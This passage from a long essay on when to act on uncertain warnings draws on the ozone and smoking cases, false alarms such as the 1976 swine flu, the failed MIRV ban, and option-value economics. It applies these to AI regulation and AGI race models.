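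Governments later tightened the Protocol's limits on CFCs. In early March 1988 the chairman of DuPont, a major CFC manufacturer, refused a request from three US senators to stop making the gases. Three weeks later, after the panel had reported, the company announced that it would phase them out. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that in September the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency cited the panel when he called for cuts beyond those in the Protocol. Governments later agreed in London to end CFC production altogether. About 25 years after the first warning, Grist reported that production had fallen to 7 per cent of its 1989 peak. The ozone hole still forms every year because CFCs released decades ago are still in the air.

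CFCs were also easier to give up than cigarettes. Industry found alternatives, and few consumers cared which chemical cooled their refrigerators. So governments' willingness to act on incomplete evidence explains only part of the difference between the two outcomes.

### Warnings that proved wrong

Smoking and CFCs were dangerous, and such examples are easy to find in hindsight. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a first volume of 14 case studies, most of them about early warnings that governments had neglected. Its successor, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), continued the effort to show how damaging it can be to neglect precaution. Because the first volume covers hazards that turned out to be real, it can show how warnings go unheeded but not how often equally plausible warnings were mistaken, or what governments would have spent by acting on all of them.

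The editors of the first volume had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in the second volume with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the supposed danger and scientists were later highly confident that it did not exist.

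| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

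The other false alarms were about the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions. Their figures discredit the critics' lists, which included both the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. But the 88 cases were complaints rather than a sample of all precautionary rules, so four out of 88 is not the error rate of such rules.

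The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low. It excludes the MMR scare, in which frightened parents left children unvaccinated although no regulator had restricted the vaccine. The 32 uncertain cases may include more false alarms. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version of the review for classing some highly uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He argued that reviewers using such criteria could miss false alarms even if there were many.

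Precaution can also do harm and waste money. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at a US army base fell ill with a new strain of influenza resembling the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. It affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated, compared with fewer than one in a million of everyone else. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The epidemic never came, and the federal government spent more than $100 million on the programme and another $83 million on compensation.

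Other harms of precaution are harder to see. US regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation from the late 1960s until the 1980s, so Americans did without a way of killing bacteria in food. One official US estimate found that the benefits of irradiation would have been more than twice its costs, though Hansen and Tickner point out that better hygiene could achieve much of the same. Money spent on a weak precaution also can't be spent on a better one. In *Risk Regulation*, Fraiberg and Trebilcock found that health and safety rules differed dramatically in their cost per life saved.

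### A test for requests to wait

Requests for more evidence, including those made in AI policy since 2024, can sound alike whether or not anyone intends to act on the answer. Five questions help to separate sound waiting from disguised inaction:

1. Which evidence are people waiting for?
2. Who is gathering it?
3. By what date will they have it?
4. What action will follow from each possible result?
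5. Will that action still be possible?

| | Cigarette companies, 1954 to 1972 | Governments and the ozone layer, 1985 to 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "Proof", which the companies did not define | The cause of the Antarctic hole and the size of the loss elsewhere |
| Who gathers it | Scientists whom the industry funded | An Antarctic expedition and an international panel |
| Date | None | Expedition results in October 1987, the panel's in March 1988, then regular assessments |
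| Action | None promised | Keep, tighten or relax the treaty's limits |
| Still possible? | Yes, but too late for smokers who had already died | Yes for future production, but not for CFCs already released |

The companies' request for research fails the test at the first question, even if every executive sincerely doubted the danger. The governments that signed the ozone treaty did not promise in advance exactly what they would do after each result, but the treaty had a procedure for changing it. Their case also shows that governments can take a first step while they wait for more evidence. The test does not settle how strong the evidence must be before a government acts, which depends on the expected harm and the cost of preventing it.

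It would have been useful in the swine flu case too. In March 1976 a member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Health officials would have looked for new outbreaks in the coming flu season and started vaccinating if they found them. The fifth question was the difficult one. In the 1957 epidemic, doctors had given only about a quarter of the vaccine doses before massive outbreaks began, and the head of the Center for Disease Control thought distribution would again take too long. This was a serious objection to leaving the vaccine in a warehouse, but a weaker one to sending it to clinics and delaying only the injections. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed stockpiling.

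## 1967 to 1993: why multiple-warhead missiles were not banned

For a short period at the end of the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union might have banned the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) before either had finished testing it. MIRVs let one missile send several warheads to different targets. Arms control officials in Washington warned that a ban would be much harder once the tests were over. President Nixon's government went on testing, and by 1973 it was looking for ways to stop the Soviet Union from acquiring MIRVs.

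### Why several warheads reward striking first

Both countries kept many of their long-range missiles in silos, which are hardened underground shafts. Suppose two hostile countries each have ten such missiles, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be confident of destroying it. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all ten can destroy only five silos. The attacker then has no missiles left, and the victim has five.

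If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker needs only seven of its ten missiles to put two warheads on each of the victim's ten silos. It keeps three missiles with nine warheads, and the victim has no land-based missiles left. Both governments can work this out, so in a crisis each would have a reason to fire first, even if neither wanted a war.

Real arsenals also included bombers and submarines, which are harder to destroy in a surprise attack, so the victim could still have retaliated. But MIRVs made land-based missiles more dangerous and more tempting to attack. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) quotes the former White House adviser McGeorge Bundy, who called a MIRV missile in a silo a "good killer, but not a good survivor".

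### The deadline set by flight tests

No military would rely on a system as complicated as a MIRV without testing it in flight, and each country could watch the other's flight tests with satellites and radar. A ban on testing could therefore stop the weapon without anyone inspecting missile bases.

After the tests, this advantage disappeared. From above, a silo looks the same whether its missile carries one warhead or several. Counting the warheads would have required inspecting the missile, and the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, as it had during the talks on the Baruch Plan. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, accidentally illustrated the difficulty when he met Henry Kissinger in March 1974. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Brezhnev opened a brass cigarette case on his desk, revealing six pointed cartridges. Kissinger asked whether it was a MIRV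 and joked that American intelligence would now report six warheads on each Soviet missile.

The chance to agree on a fair ban ended before the chance to verify one. The United States finished its tests of multiple-warhead missiles in the summer of 1970, and the Soviet Union did not begin its own until 1973. In between, the Americans could still have checked from outside the Soviet Union whether it was obeying a test ban. But the Soviets had little reason to agree, because they would have been giving up a weapon that the United States had already developed.

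### The year lost between two presidents

President Johnson approved the MIRV programme in January 1965. The Soviet Union was working on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems to shoot down incoming warheads, and an attacker could overwhelm such a system by sending more warheads than it had interceptors. MIRVs were also a cheap way to add warheads, because the United States could put them on missiles it already had.

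Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, nevertheless opposed the programme, as did the State Department. They expected the Soviets to respond with MIRVs of their own. In January 1967 State Department experts proposed a ban on testing any new strategic weapon, which would have covered MIRVs without naming them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to speed up the programme and insisted that a ban would need inspectors on the ground.

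At that point the Soviets were not ready to bargain. They had fewer missiles and wanted to catch up first. When Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that summer, Kosygin avoided the subject. In June 1968 he wrote that he was willing to talk in more detail. The United States flew its first MIRV test on 16 August, and a few days later Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, which stopped the talks before they started. Raymond Garthoff, an American official who worked on the preparations, later argued that Johnson would have been prepared to propose a complete ban on both MIRVs and missile defences.

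Nixon won the election that November. Clark Clifford, who had replaced McNamara, predicted that the new government might need a year to get back to the same point. Exploratory Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969, a year after the election. Testing continued in the meantime. According to a White House memorandum that Kieninger found, the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on its land-based missiles by June 1969 and planned 21 more over the next twelve months.

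### The argument inside the Nixon administration

Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would lead the American delegation, wanted both countries to "stop where we are". They would build no more long-range missiles or missile defences and would test no new types, including MIRVs. His agency pointed out that if the Soviets put eight warheads on each of 400 large missiles, they could aim 3,200 warheads at the silos of America's 1,054 land-based missiles.

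Officials from across the government examined his plan on 19 June 1969. The State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* record an estimate that 79 per cent of American land-based missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978 if both sides accepted the freeze, compared with 44 per cent without an agreement. The CIA's representative said a complete freeze would be the easiest agreement to verify, because any new test or construction would be suspicious.

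The general representing the Joint Chiefs replied that controlling technology was neither feasible nor desirable. Smith thought this would make arms control pointless, since its purpose was to control technology. Laurence Lynn of Kissinger's staff argued that once the United States had stopped its own programmes, even a small Soviet violation would be alarming, and Washington could not respond without breaking the agreement itself. A freeze might therefore make governments nervous even if it was easy to monitor.

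The National Security Council, where the president meets his senior advisers on defence and foreign policy, had discussed MIRVs shortly before. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Nixon called Smith's plan "a gimmick" that neither side would accept as a basis for negotiation. He asked General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether it would bother him to stop testing for a year. Wheeler said it would, because the American system was not yet good enough and the Soviet one might be.

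He was worried about Soviet tests of a simpler weapon that scattered three warheads around a single target. Some officials thought this weapon might already have given the Soviets much of what they needed. If so, a halt would have left the Americans behind.

Nixon also asked why MIRVs mattered so much, and whether it was because they could hit more targets. Wheeler answered, "Targets." Later in the meeting Nixon said that the ability to attack the other side's weapons "can be an asset". Getting past Soviet missile defences was therefore only one of MIRVs' attractions. Smith said that in ten years' time both countries would be worse off with MIRVs.

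Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, made the best case for delay, though he was not enthusiastic about Smith's plan. Later that month, he argued in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to the President’s Assistant* that the government did not yet need to know whether it wanted a MIRV ban, but might lose the chance to choose one if testing continued during the talks. He suggested that both countries pause MIRV tests and some deployments while they negotiated, so that a ban would remain possible until Washington had seen what the Soviets wanted.

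Laird was describing a way to preserve option value, but his pause had drawbacks. It would have delayed the main American answer to a rapid Soviet build-up, and Smith himself conceded that a government might find it very hard to leave a moratorium after joining. Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had already told the president in May that a moratorium would limit his freedom to act. By September Laird had turned against a MIRV ban too, because he thought the United States could not monitor Soviet missile defences well enough, and the tests continued.

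### The two proposals of April 1970

Nixon did not let his delegation propose a MIRV ban in Helsinki, or even explore what the Soviets thought of one. He had told Kissinger in October 1969 that MIRVs were the only issue on which "we really want to hold the line". Smith noticed that the Soviet delegates did not raise the subject either, and thought they might be waiting for Congress and public opinion to force the Americans to raise it.

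Pressure to limit these weapons was growing. Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican, had been asking Nixon for a moratorium on tests since April 1969. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for his resolution, which called for both sides to suspend deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons immediately but did not bind the president. In March 1970 Spiers (1970), in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, had advised the State Department's leadership that a MIRV ban with very low levels of missile defence would serve American security best. He did not think the government had to decide before the next round of talks, provided its negotiators kept the option open. But the test programme was only months from completion, so instructions to negotiators could not keep the option open for long.

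A week before that round began in Vienna, the US government still had not agreed on a position. Nixon grew bored with the discussion and left the choice to Kissinger. The American delegation then proposed a MIRV ban after all, and the Soviets responded with their own proposal for a ban.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Ban | No ban |
| Production | No ban | Ban |
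| Deployment | Ban | Ban |
| Checking | Inspectors on the ground | No inspectors |

Each government's proposal left it free to do what it most needed. The Americans had nearly finished testing, so they could have accepted a test ban and still manufactured MIRVs and kept them in storage. The Soviets had not begun testing, and their proposed ban on production would have let them test until they caught up. That ban would also have been almost impossible to check, because satellites cannot show what a factory is making.

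The official American account in the *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) blamed the Soviets, claiming that the United States had tried to limit the most verifiable activities and that Moscow had in effect refused. This is a fair criticism of the Soviet proposal, but it omits that the White House had demanded inspectors knowing that Moscow would say no. At the end of May, a committee of outside advisers under John McCloy, a veteran of several administrations, told Nixon that American intelligence could safely monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors.

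The American offer had other conditions, some of which the arms control historian Michael Krepon lists in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). The Soviets would have had to dismantle early warning radars, accept limits on improvements to their anti-aircraft missiles and let inspectors examine those missiles too. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the offer would give the government "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations".

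McCloy complained to Nixon in June that the offer was unreasonable and almost guaranteed a new round of competition. He also doubted that the two governments could negotiate a MIRV ban later if they separated it from the rest of the package. Smith kept seeking a ban before American forces deployed the weapon. But that summer the United States completed its tests, and the Soviets would no longer consider a ban on flight tests alone.

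### SALT I and the Soviet response

Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The ABM Treaty allowed each country only two missile defence sites. The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years but did not limit MIRVs or warheads. The Soviet Union could have about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054. The American government accepted the smaller number partly because it had more warheads. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, put the totals at about 5,900 American and 3,700 Soviet warheads on land-based and submarine missiles.

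The ABM Treaty removed much of the original reason for MIRVs, since neither country could now build a large missile defence. Kissinger had told Nixon in a July 1970 memorandum that limits on Soviet defences would bring increasing pressure to curtail or end the MIRV programme. Krepon, who discusses the memorandum in Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012), notes that this prediction was wrong. By then the military wanted MIRVs to reach more targets and to make up for the larger number of Soviet missiles, so the programme survived the loss of its first justification, a small example of entrenchment.

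In June 1972 Kissinger told senators he was confident that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the life of the agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. The Soviets started testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. They were soon adding about 500 warheads a year to their land-based missiles, which were generally larger than the American ones and could carry more warheads.

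Kissinger had begun to worry about Soviet MIRVs before the first Soviet test. In the spring of 1973, his *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* set out three ways of limiting them, each of which by then had a drawback.

- Under a total freeze, the Soviets would get no MIRVs. The United States would stop at 350 land-based and 416 submarine missiles with MIRVs, instead of the 550 and 496 it had planned, and would probably have to give up its new Trident submarine missile.
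- A ban limited to the heaviest land-based missiles would cost the Americans nothing, since they had no plans for such missiles. But the Soviets could still put MIRVs on 1,100 lighter ones.
- A freeze on land-based MIRVs would leave the United States with 350 such missiles and the Soviet Union with none. The Soviets could have MIRVs on submarines and keep their larger total number of missiles.

Nixon approved the third, although Kissinger had warned him that the Soviets might well reject it. Brezhnev flatly rejected it in May. That August, Kissinger told a colleague that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". The following March, according to another State Department record, Brezhnev told Kissinger, "We have developed a MIRV."

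Kissinger could obtain only a high limit on MIRVs. In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Ford, Nixon's successor, agreed at Vladivostok that each country could have MIRVs on up to 1,320 missiles. Critics in Washington attacked even this as too generous to the Soviets. The limit became part of the SALT II treaty of 1979, which the US Senate never approved.

### Regret and responsibility

Shortly after Vladivostok, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. William Hyland, who had worked for him on the National Security Council staff, wrote in a 1987 memoir that the refusal to ban MIRVs was the key decision in the history of SALT I and had damaged American security.

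Kissinger's words in 1974 suggest an oversight, but Krepon argues in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) that every important participant knew what would follow. The records of 1969 and 1970 support him on the main point. Smith had raised the long-term danger in front of Nixon, the Senate had voted, McCloy had written to the president, and Kissinger himself had explained in July 1970 how Soviet MIRVs would threaten American silos. A former official similarly complained in *Kissinger the Revisionist*, a 1987 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, that Kissinger had resented and ignored the Senate's warning.

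The White House wanted MIRVs and expected the American advantage to last longer than it did. In *A New Approach to Arms Control*, published in Time in 1983, Kissinger recalled doubting that the Soviets could make their warheads accurate enough to threaten American missiles in the foreseeable future. He also gave a reason that deserves more weight, which was that the Soviets were building missiles quickly and MIRVs were the only new American offensive programme that Congress had funded. Laird defended the decision on similar grounds in 1985, writing that many members of Congress were hostile to defence spending and that MIRVs were the only practical response available.

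Kissinger's third reason was that the Soviets "ignored our hints" to discuss a MIRV ban. They did not raise the subject in Helsinki, but Nixon had forbidden his own delegation to raise it, and the Soviets made a formal proposal on MIRVs as soon as the next round began. Kissinger's explanation is also hard to reconcile with the government's claim in 1972 that it had tried to negotiate and been refused.

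Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, remembered Kissinger joking that the Soviets were very smart to suggest banning something that only the Americans had. In their memoirs, Dobrynin was defending his government and Kissinger was defending himself, but on this question the American documents are much closer to Dobrynin's account.

A serious offer might still have failed. Hyland doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a MIRV ban and strict limits on missile defence, and then persuaded Moscow to agree. Krepon thinks that hard-liners in both capitals considered MIRVs necessary. The strongest evidence of Soviet interest concerns missile defence, which Moscow repeatedly offered to limit in 1970. Kieninger, who relies mainly on American sources, believes that Nixon had a unique opportunity to stop the arms race but admits that nobody knows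 whether the Soviets would have accepted Smith's freeze. The simplest way to find out would have been to propose a pause in testing in early 1969.

### The attempt to ban them later

The two sides did not sign a ban until January 1993, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. In the START II treaty, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin agreed to eliminate all land-based missiles with more than one warhead and to cut each country's long-range warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500. The treaty still allowed submarine missiles to carry several warheads.

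A test ban could no longer stop multiple-warhead missiles, so the two governments had to destroy missiles or remove warheads from them, and let inspectors confirm that they had done so. The Soviet government had accepted such inspections in START I, signed in 1991, after refusing them for decades. In the meantime, each country had paid for an arsenal of more than 10,000 strategic warheads.

Even then, the two countries did not get the ban. The US Senate approved START II in 1996. The Russian parliament did not approve it until 2000, and tied its approval to the ABM Treaty, because Russia did not want to give up its multiple-warhead missiles while the United States was free to build defences against its remaining missiles. In June 2002 the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which had never entered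 into force.

The New START treaty of 2010 limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads but let it decide how many to put on each missile. The United States chose to reduce all its land-based missiles to a single warhead each and finished in 2014, while Russia kept building new ones that carry several. Inspectors could visit missile bases and count the warheads on a missile until the pandemic stopped the visits in 2020. The visits never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

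New START expired on 5 February 2026, after the one extension it allowed. That left no treaty limiting how many long-range warheads the United States and Russia could deploy. China, which also has missiles with MIRVs, had never joined any of these agreements. The American Minuteman III missile can carry up to three warheads, so the United States could put back some of those it removed. Russia could also add warheads to its existing missiles, and neither country has inspectors in the other to count them.

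## 1974 onward: how economists calculate the value of waiting

In 1969 Melvin Laird suggested pausing MIRV tests so that the United States could put off its decision on a ban without losing the chance to make one. In 1974 economists published two mathematical treatments of the similar problem of when to put off an irreversible decision. Opponents of AI bills have since used the idea to argue for waiting.

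### Land that nobody can restore

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher asked how uncertainty about environmental damage should affect whether to go ahead with a project. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates their model in its simplest form. A government can develop a tract of land now or leave it alone and decide later. Development is permanent. Nobody yet knows what the undeveloped land will be worth, but everyone will by the time of the second decision.

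Suppose that in the second period land will be worth 50 if developed and either 0 or 90, with equal probability, if left undeveloped. Undeveloped land is worth 45 on average, so a planner who compares only averages will develop it. A planner who waits until the value of the undeveloped land is known can then choose the better use, which will be worth 50 or 90 with equal probability, or 70 on average. The option value is the 20 by which this exceeds the value of developed land. The planner should wait unless developing the land at once would earn more than 20 in the first period.

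Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, had used the averages. He also shows that option value is never negative, because a planner who learns nothing useful can still make the original choice. Option value does not depend on a dislike of risk.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, similarly concluded that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often. His example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

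In both cases building was the irreversible step, so the theory favoured holding back construction. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy would generally restrict the damaging activity to some extent. The same reasoning can support an early rule on AI if the rule prevents something irreversible, such as the publication of a model's weights, and the government can repeal the rule later. But rules can also have irreversible costs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives the example of a company buying equipment with only one use that it cannot easily convert if the policy changes.

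### A factory now or next year

In their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to business. Fisher showed that their option value is mathematically the same as the environmental one.

An earlier paper, Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), has an example. A company can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the factory's expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now has an expected profit of $300. If the company waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected profit is $386 in today's money. Waiting is worth an extra $86, even though the company gives up a year's sales.

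In this example, the company should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because the sales lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bad investment. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had already stated the general rule that investors should commit only when the loss from deferring a project exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting.

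All these calculations assume that the same action is still available after the wait. Pindyck points out that if a company must build now or never, it should build now, since it has no option to preserve. He mentions a lease about to expire, and a market with room for only one firm when a competitor is about to enter. The less time a company has to delay, the less irreversibility should affect its decision.

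The calculations also assume that the decision-maker will learn something. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that in Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. But sometimes people can learn only by going ahead. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier (1997) uses the release of genetically modified organisms to show that the argument for waiting can disappear in such cases.

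### When the action may disappear

Suppose a danger has a 20 per cent probability of being real. If it is real, it will do harm valued at 100 unless someone acts. Acting costs 10 whether or not the danger is real. Acting now prevents an expected harm of 20 at a cost of 10, for an expected net benefit of 10.

Now suppose research will show for certain whether the danger is real, and the action will still be available afterward. Someone who waits will act only in the 20 per cent of cases where the danger is real, and will gain 90 in each, so waiting is worth 18. It beats acting now because it avoids the 80 per cent chance of spending 10 on a danger that does not exist.

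If *h* is the probability that the action becomes impossible during the wait, then waiting is worth 18(1 − *h*). Waiting is better than acting now only when *h* is below 44 per cent.

Research may also miss a real danger, or find it too late. If the evidence reveals only 60 per cent of real dangers in time, with no false alarms, waiting is worth 10.8(1 − *h*), and the limit on *h* falls to about 7 per cent. If it reveals less than about 56 per cent, waiting gains nothing even when the action is certain to remain available, because the decision-maker would still be worried enough to act after finding nothing.

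For the general formula, let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm, *c* the cost of acting, and *s* the share of real dangers that the evidence reveals in time. If acting now is worth anything at all, waiting is better only when

(1 − *h*) × *s* × *p* × (*H* − *c*) > *pH* − *c*

which means that *h* must be below

1 − (*pH* − *c*) ÷ [*s* × *p* × (*H* − *c*)].

If *pH* is less than *c*, acting now would lose money on average, and waiting is better whatever the value of *h*. In the following table, the harm is always 100 and the cost is always 10.

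| Probability that the danger is real | Value of acting now | Highest *h* at which to wait, perfect evidence | Highest *h* at which to wait, evidence that reveals 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5 | 63% | 38% |
| 20% | 10 | 44% | 7% |
| 30% | 20 | 26% | Never wait |
| 50% | 40 | 11% | Never wait |

Two people can therefore agree about *h* and the quality of the research but disagree about whether to wait. Someone who thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the danger is real can accept a much larger risk of losing the option to act than someone who thinks the chance is 30 per cent.

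The length of the wait also matters. If an action has a 10 per cent chance of becoming unavailable each year, the chance that it is gone is 41 per cent after five years and 47 per cent after six. With the original figures and perfect evidence, waiting five years for a study is only just worthwhile, and six years is too long. With the weaker evidence, waiting even one year is not worthwhile.

### When delay raises the cost

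More often, the action remains possible but becomes more expensive. The later, higher cost then replaces *c* on the left-hand side of the formula. With perfect evidence and no risk of losing the action, the cost in the original example could rise from 10 to 50 before waiting became the worse choice. This is because someone who waits pays the higher cost only if the danger turns out to be real, which happens one time in five. If the evidence reveals only 60 per cent of dangers, the cost can rise only to about 17.

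Harm done during the wait has the same effect as a higher cost, because acting later cannot prevent it. If the later cost and the interim harm together reach 100, waiting is worth nothing, even though the action is still possible.

A higher cost also means that waiting is worthwhile only at a lower risk of losing the action altogether. If the cost triples to 30, the limit on *h* with perfect evidence falls from 44 to 29 per cent.

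A decision-maker may also be able to reduce *h*, as Laird wanted to do by pausing the tests. Suppose *h* is 60 per cent, so that acting now is worth 10 and waiting only 7.2. A temporary measure that costs 3 and reduces *h* to 10 per cent would make waiting worth 13.2 after subtracting the cost. This is better than acting now or waiting without the measure, provided the measure really is temporary and somebody gathers the evidence in the meantime.

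### Adopting a technology slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) use similar reasoning to ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses in many sectors, which they call a disaster. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it seem less likely. If one happens, some sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

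Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. Adoption should speed up once people are fairly confident that no disaster is coming.

They illustrate this with a 20 per cent initial probability of disaster. They assume that if a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average and does damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Half the sectors using the technology cannot then switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, its estimated probability falls to about 8 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

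In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because a faster-growing technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Faster growth also gives the distant future more weight in the calculation, so a short delay at the start matters less.

Private companies would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use at different rates in different sectors, or banning it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

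In this model, adopting the technology is irreversible, but waiting never removes the option to adopt it later. Society gives up some output by waiting, but no foreign rival can take advantage of the delay. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. They also say there is a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the figures, so the 40 and 60 years illustrate how the model works and are not a timetable for AI.

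### A race in which nobody gains by waiting

David Tan adds a rival in his draft paper *The Suicide Region* (2025). Two countries race to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. The first to deploy it safely wins nearly everything, but if a deployment goes wrong, both countries suffer the same catastrophe.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that deployment costs 10, the prize is worth 60, a catastrophe costs each country 100, and deployment has a 50 per cent chance of going well. The country that deploys first can expect to lose 30 (half of 60, minus half of 100, minus 10). A country that lets its rival deploy first gets no prize but still faces a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, so it can expect to lose 50. If neither deploys, both get zero. But a country that expects its rival to deploy does better by deploying first.

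Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers it runs from 20 to 120. Below 20, being first isn't worth the cost of deployment. Above 120, deployment is worthwhile even after allowing for the catastrophe.

The size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to go first, because a larger catastrophe lowers both countries' expected results by the same amount. If it cost 200 instead of 100, the leader could expect to lose 80 and the follower 100, so going first would still be better by 20. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that does not attack can usually expect to avoid the war, so a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive without making restraint any worse.

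This is why Tan doubts that a smaller disaster, often called a warning shot, would stop the race. It might convince both governments that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but it would not change the advantage of going first. It could even speed up the race if each government believed its own system was safer than its rival's, because the worse the catastrophe they feared, the more each would want to deploy before the other.

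The result depends on what governments learn from the smaller disaster. Tan assumes that they revise their estimate of the damage. If they also decided that deployment was less likely to succeed, the prize would be less attractive. In the example, a country would no longer want to go first if it put the chance of success below about 17 per cent. But when the prize is very large compared with the cost of deployment, governments would have to become extremely pessimistic before this changed the result.

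The model also assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy with the same chance of disaster. Under this assumption, one country's restraint cannot persuade the other to wait or give it time to make its system safer.

Tan thinks waiting would regain its value if the winner had to share the prize or pay a penalty for causing a catastrophe. A warning shot could help if it led governments to make such changes. If the winner takes everything, Tan's equations imply that the penalty would have to be as large as each country's loss from the catastrophe. The paper's separate formula for the penalty gives zero in this case, which appears to be a mistake. No one could pay such a sum after a global catastrophe, so governments would have to collect much of it in advance.

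Reliable monitoring would help while both countries were far from deployment, because each could see that it had time. Close to deployment, monitoring might make matters worse, because a country that saw it was losing might deploy an unsafe system first.

### Can a compulsory delay make AI less safe?

A government might try to slow such a race by making companies wait before they release a new model. Qi (2026) argues in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that this would backfire. The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and Qi describes it as preliminary and incomplete.

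In Qi's model, two companies develop AI systems that become better and safer with time. The first to release gets the larger share of the market, so both release too early. Qi then adds a rule that a company must announce that its system is finished, stop working on it, and wait a fixed period before release. Qi claims that companies would announce earlier by exactly the length of the wait, so they would release on the same day as before but with less developed systems. In the paper's numerical example, a delay half as long as the original development time would reduce the released system's quality from about 32 to 17 per cent of the maximum.

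But the proof does not establish Qi's conclusion. A fixed waiting period postpones the profits from every possible announcement date by the same amount, so it gives neither company a reason to announce earlier. Under the paper's profit formula, the companies would finish systems of the same quality as before and release them later. The conclusion would require some further pressure, such as a fixed deadline for reaching the market.

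Qi acknowledges that the result depends on freezing the system during the wait, and that a delay would make the released system better if companies could keep improving it. Qi prefers a minimum quality standard, because companies would have to keep working until their systems passed. Qi mentions China's review of some AI services before release as a possible real example, but leaves open whether it has made those services worse.

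### The missing number

None of these models includes an estimate of *h*. Acemoglu and Lensman come closest when they assume that half the sectors could not give up the new technology after a disaster, but they chose that figure for illustration rather than measuring it. Tan and Qi work out when rivals would move under certain assumptions, not how long a real government has to act.

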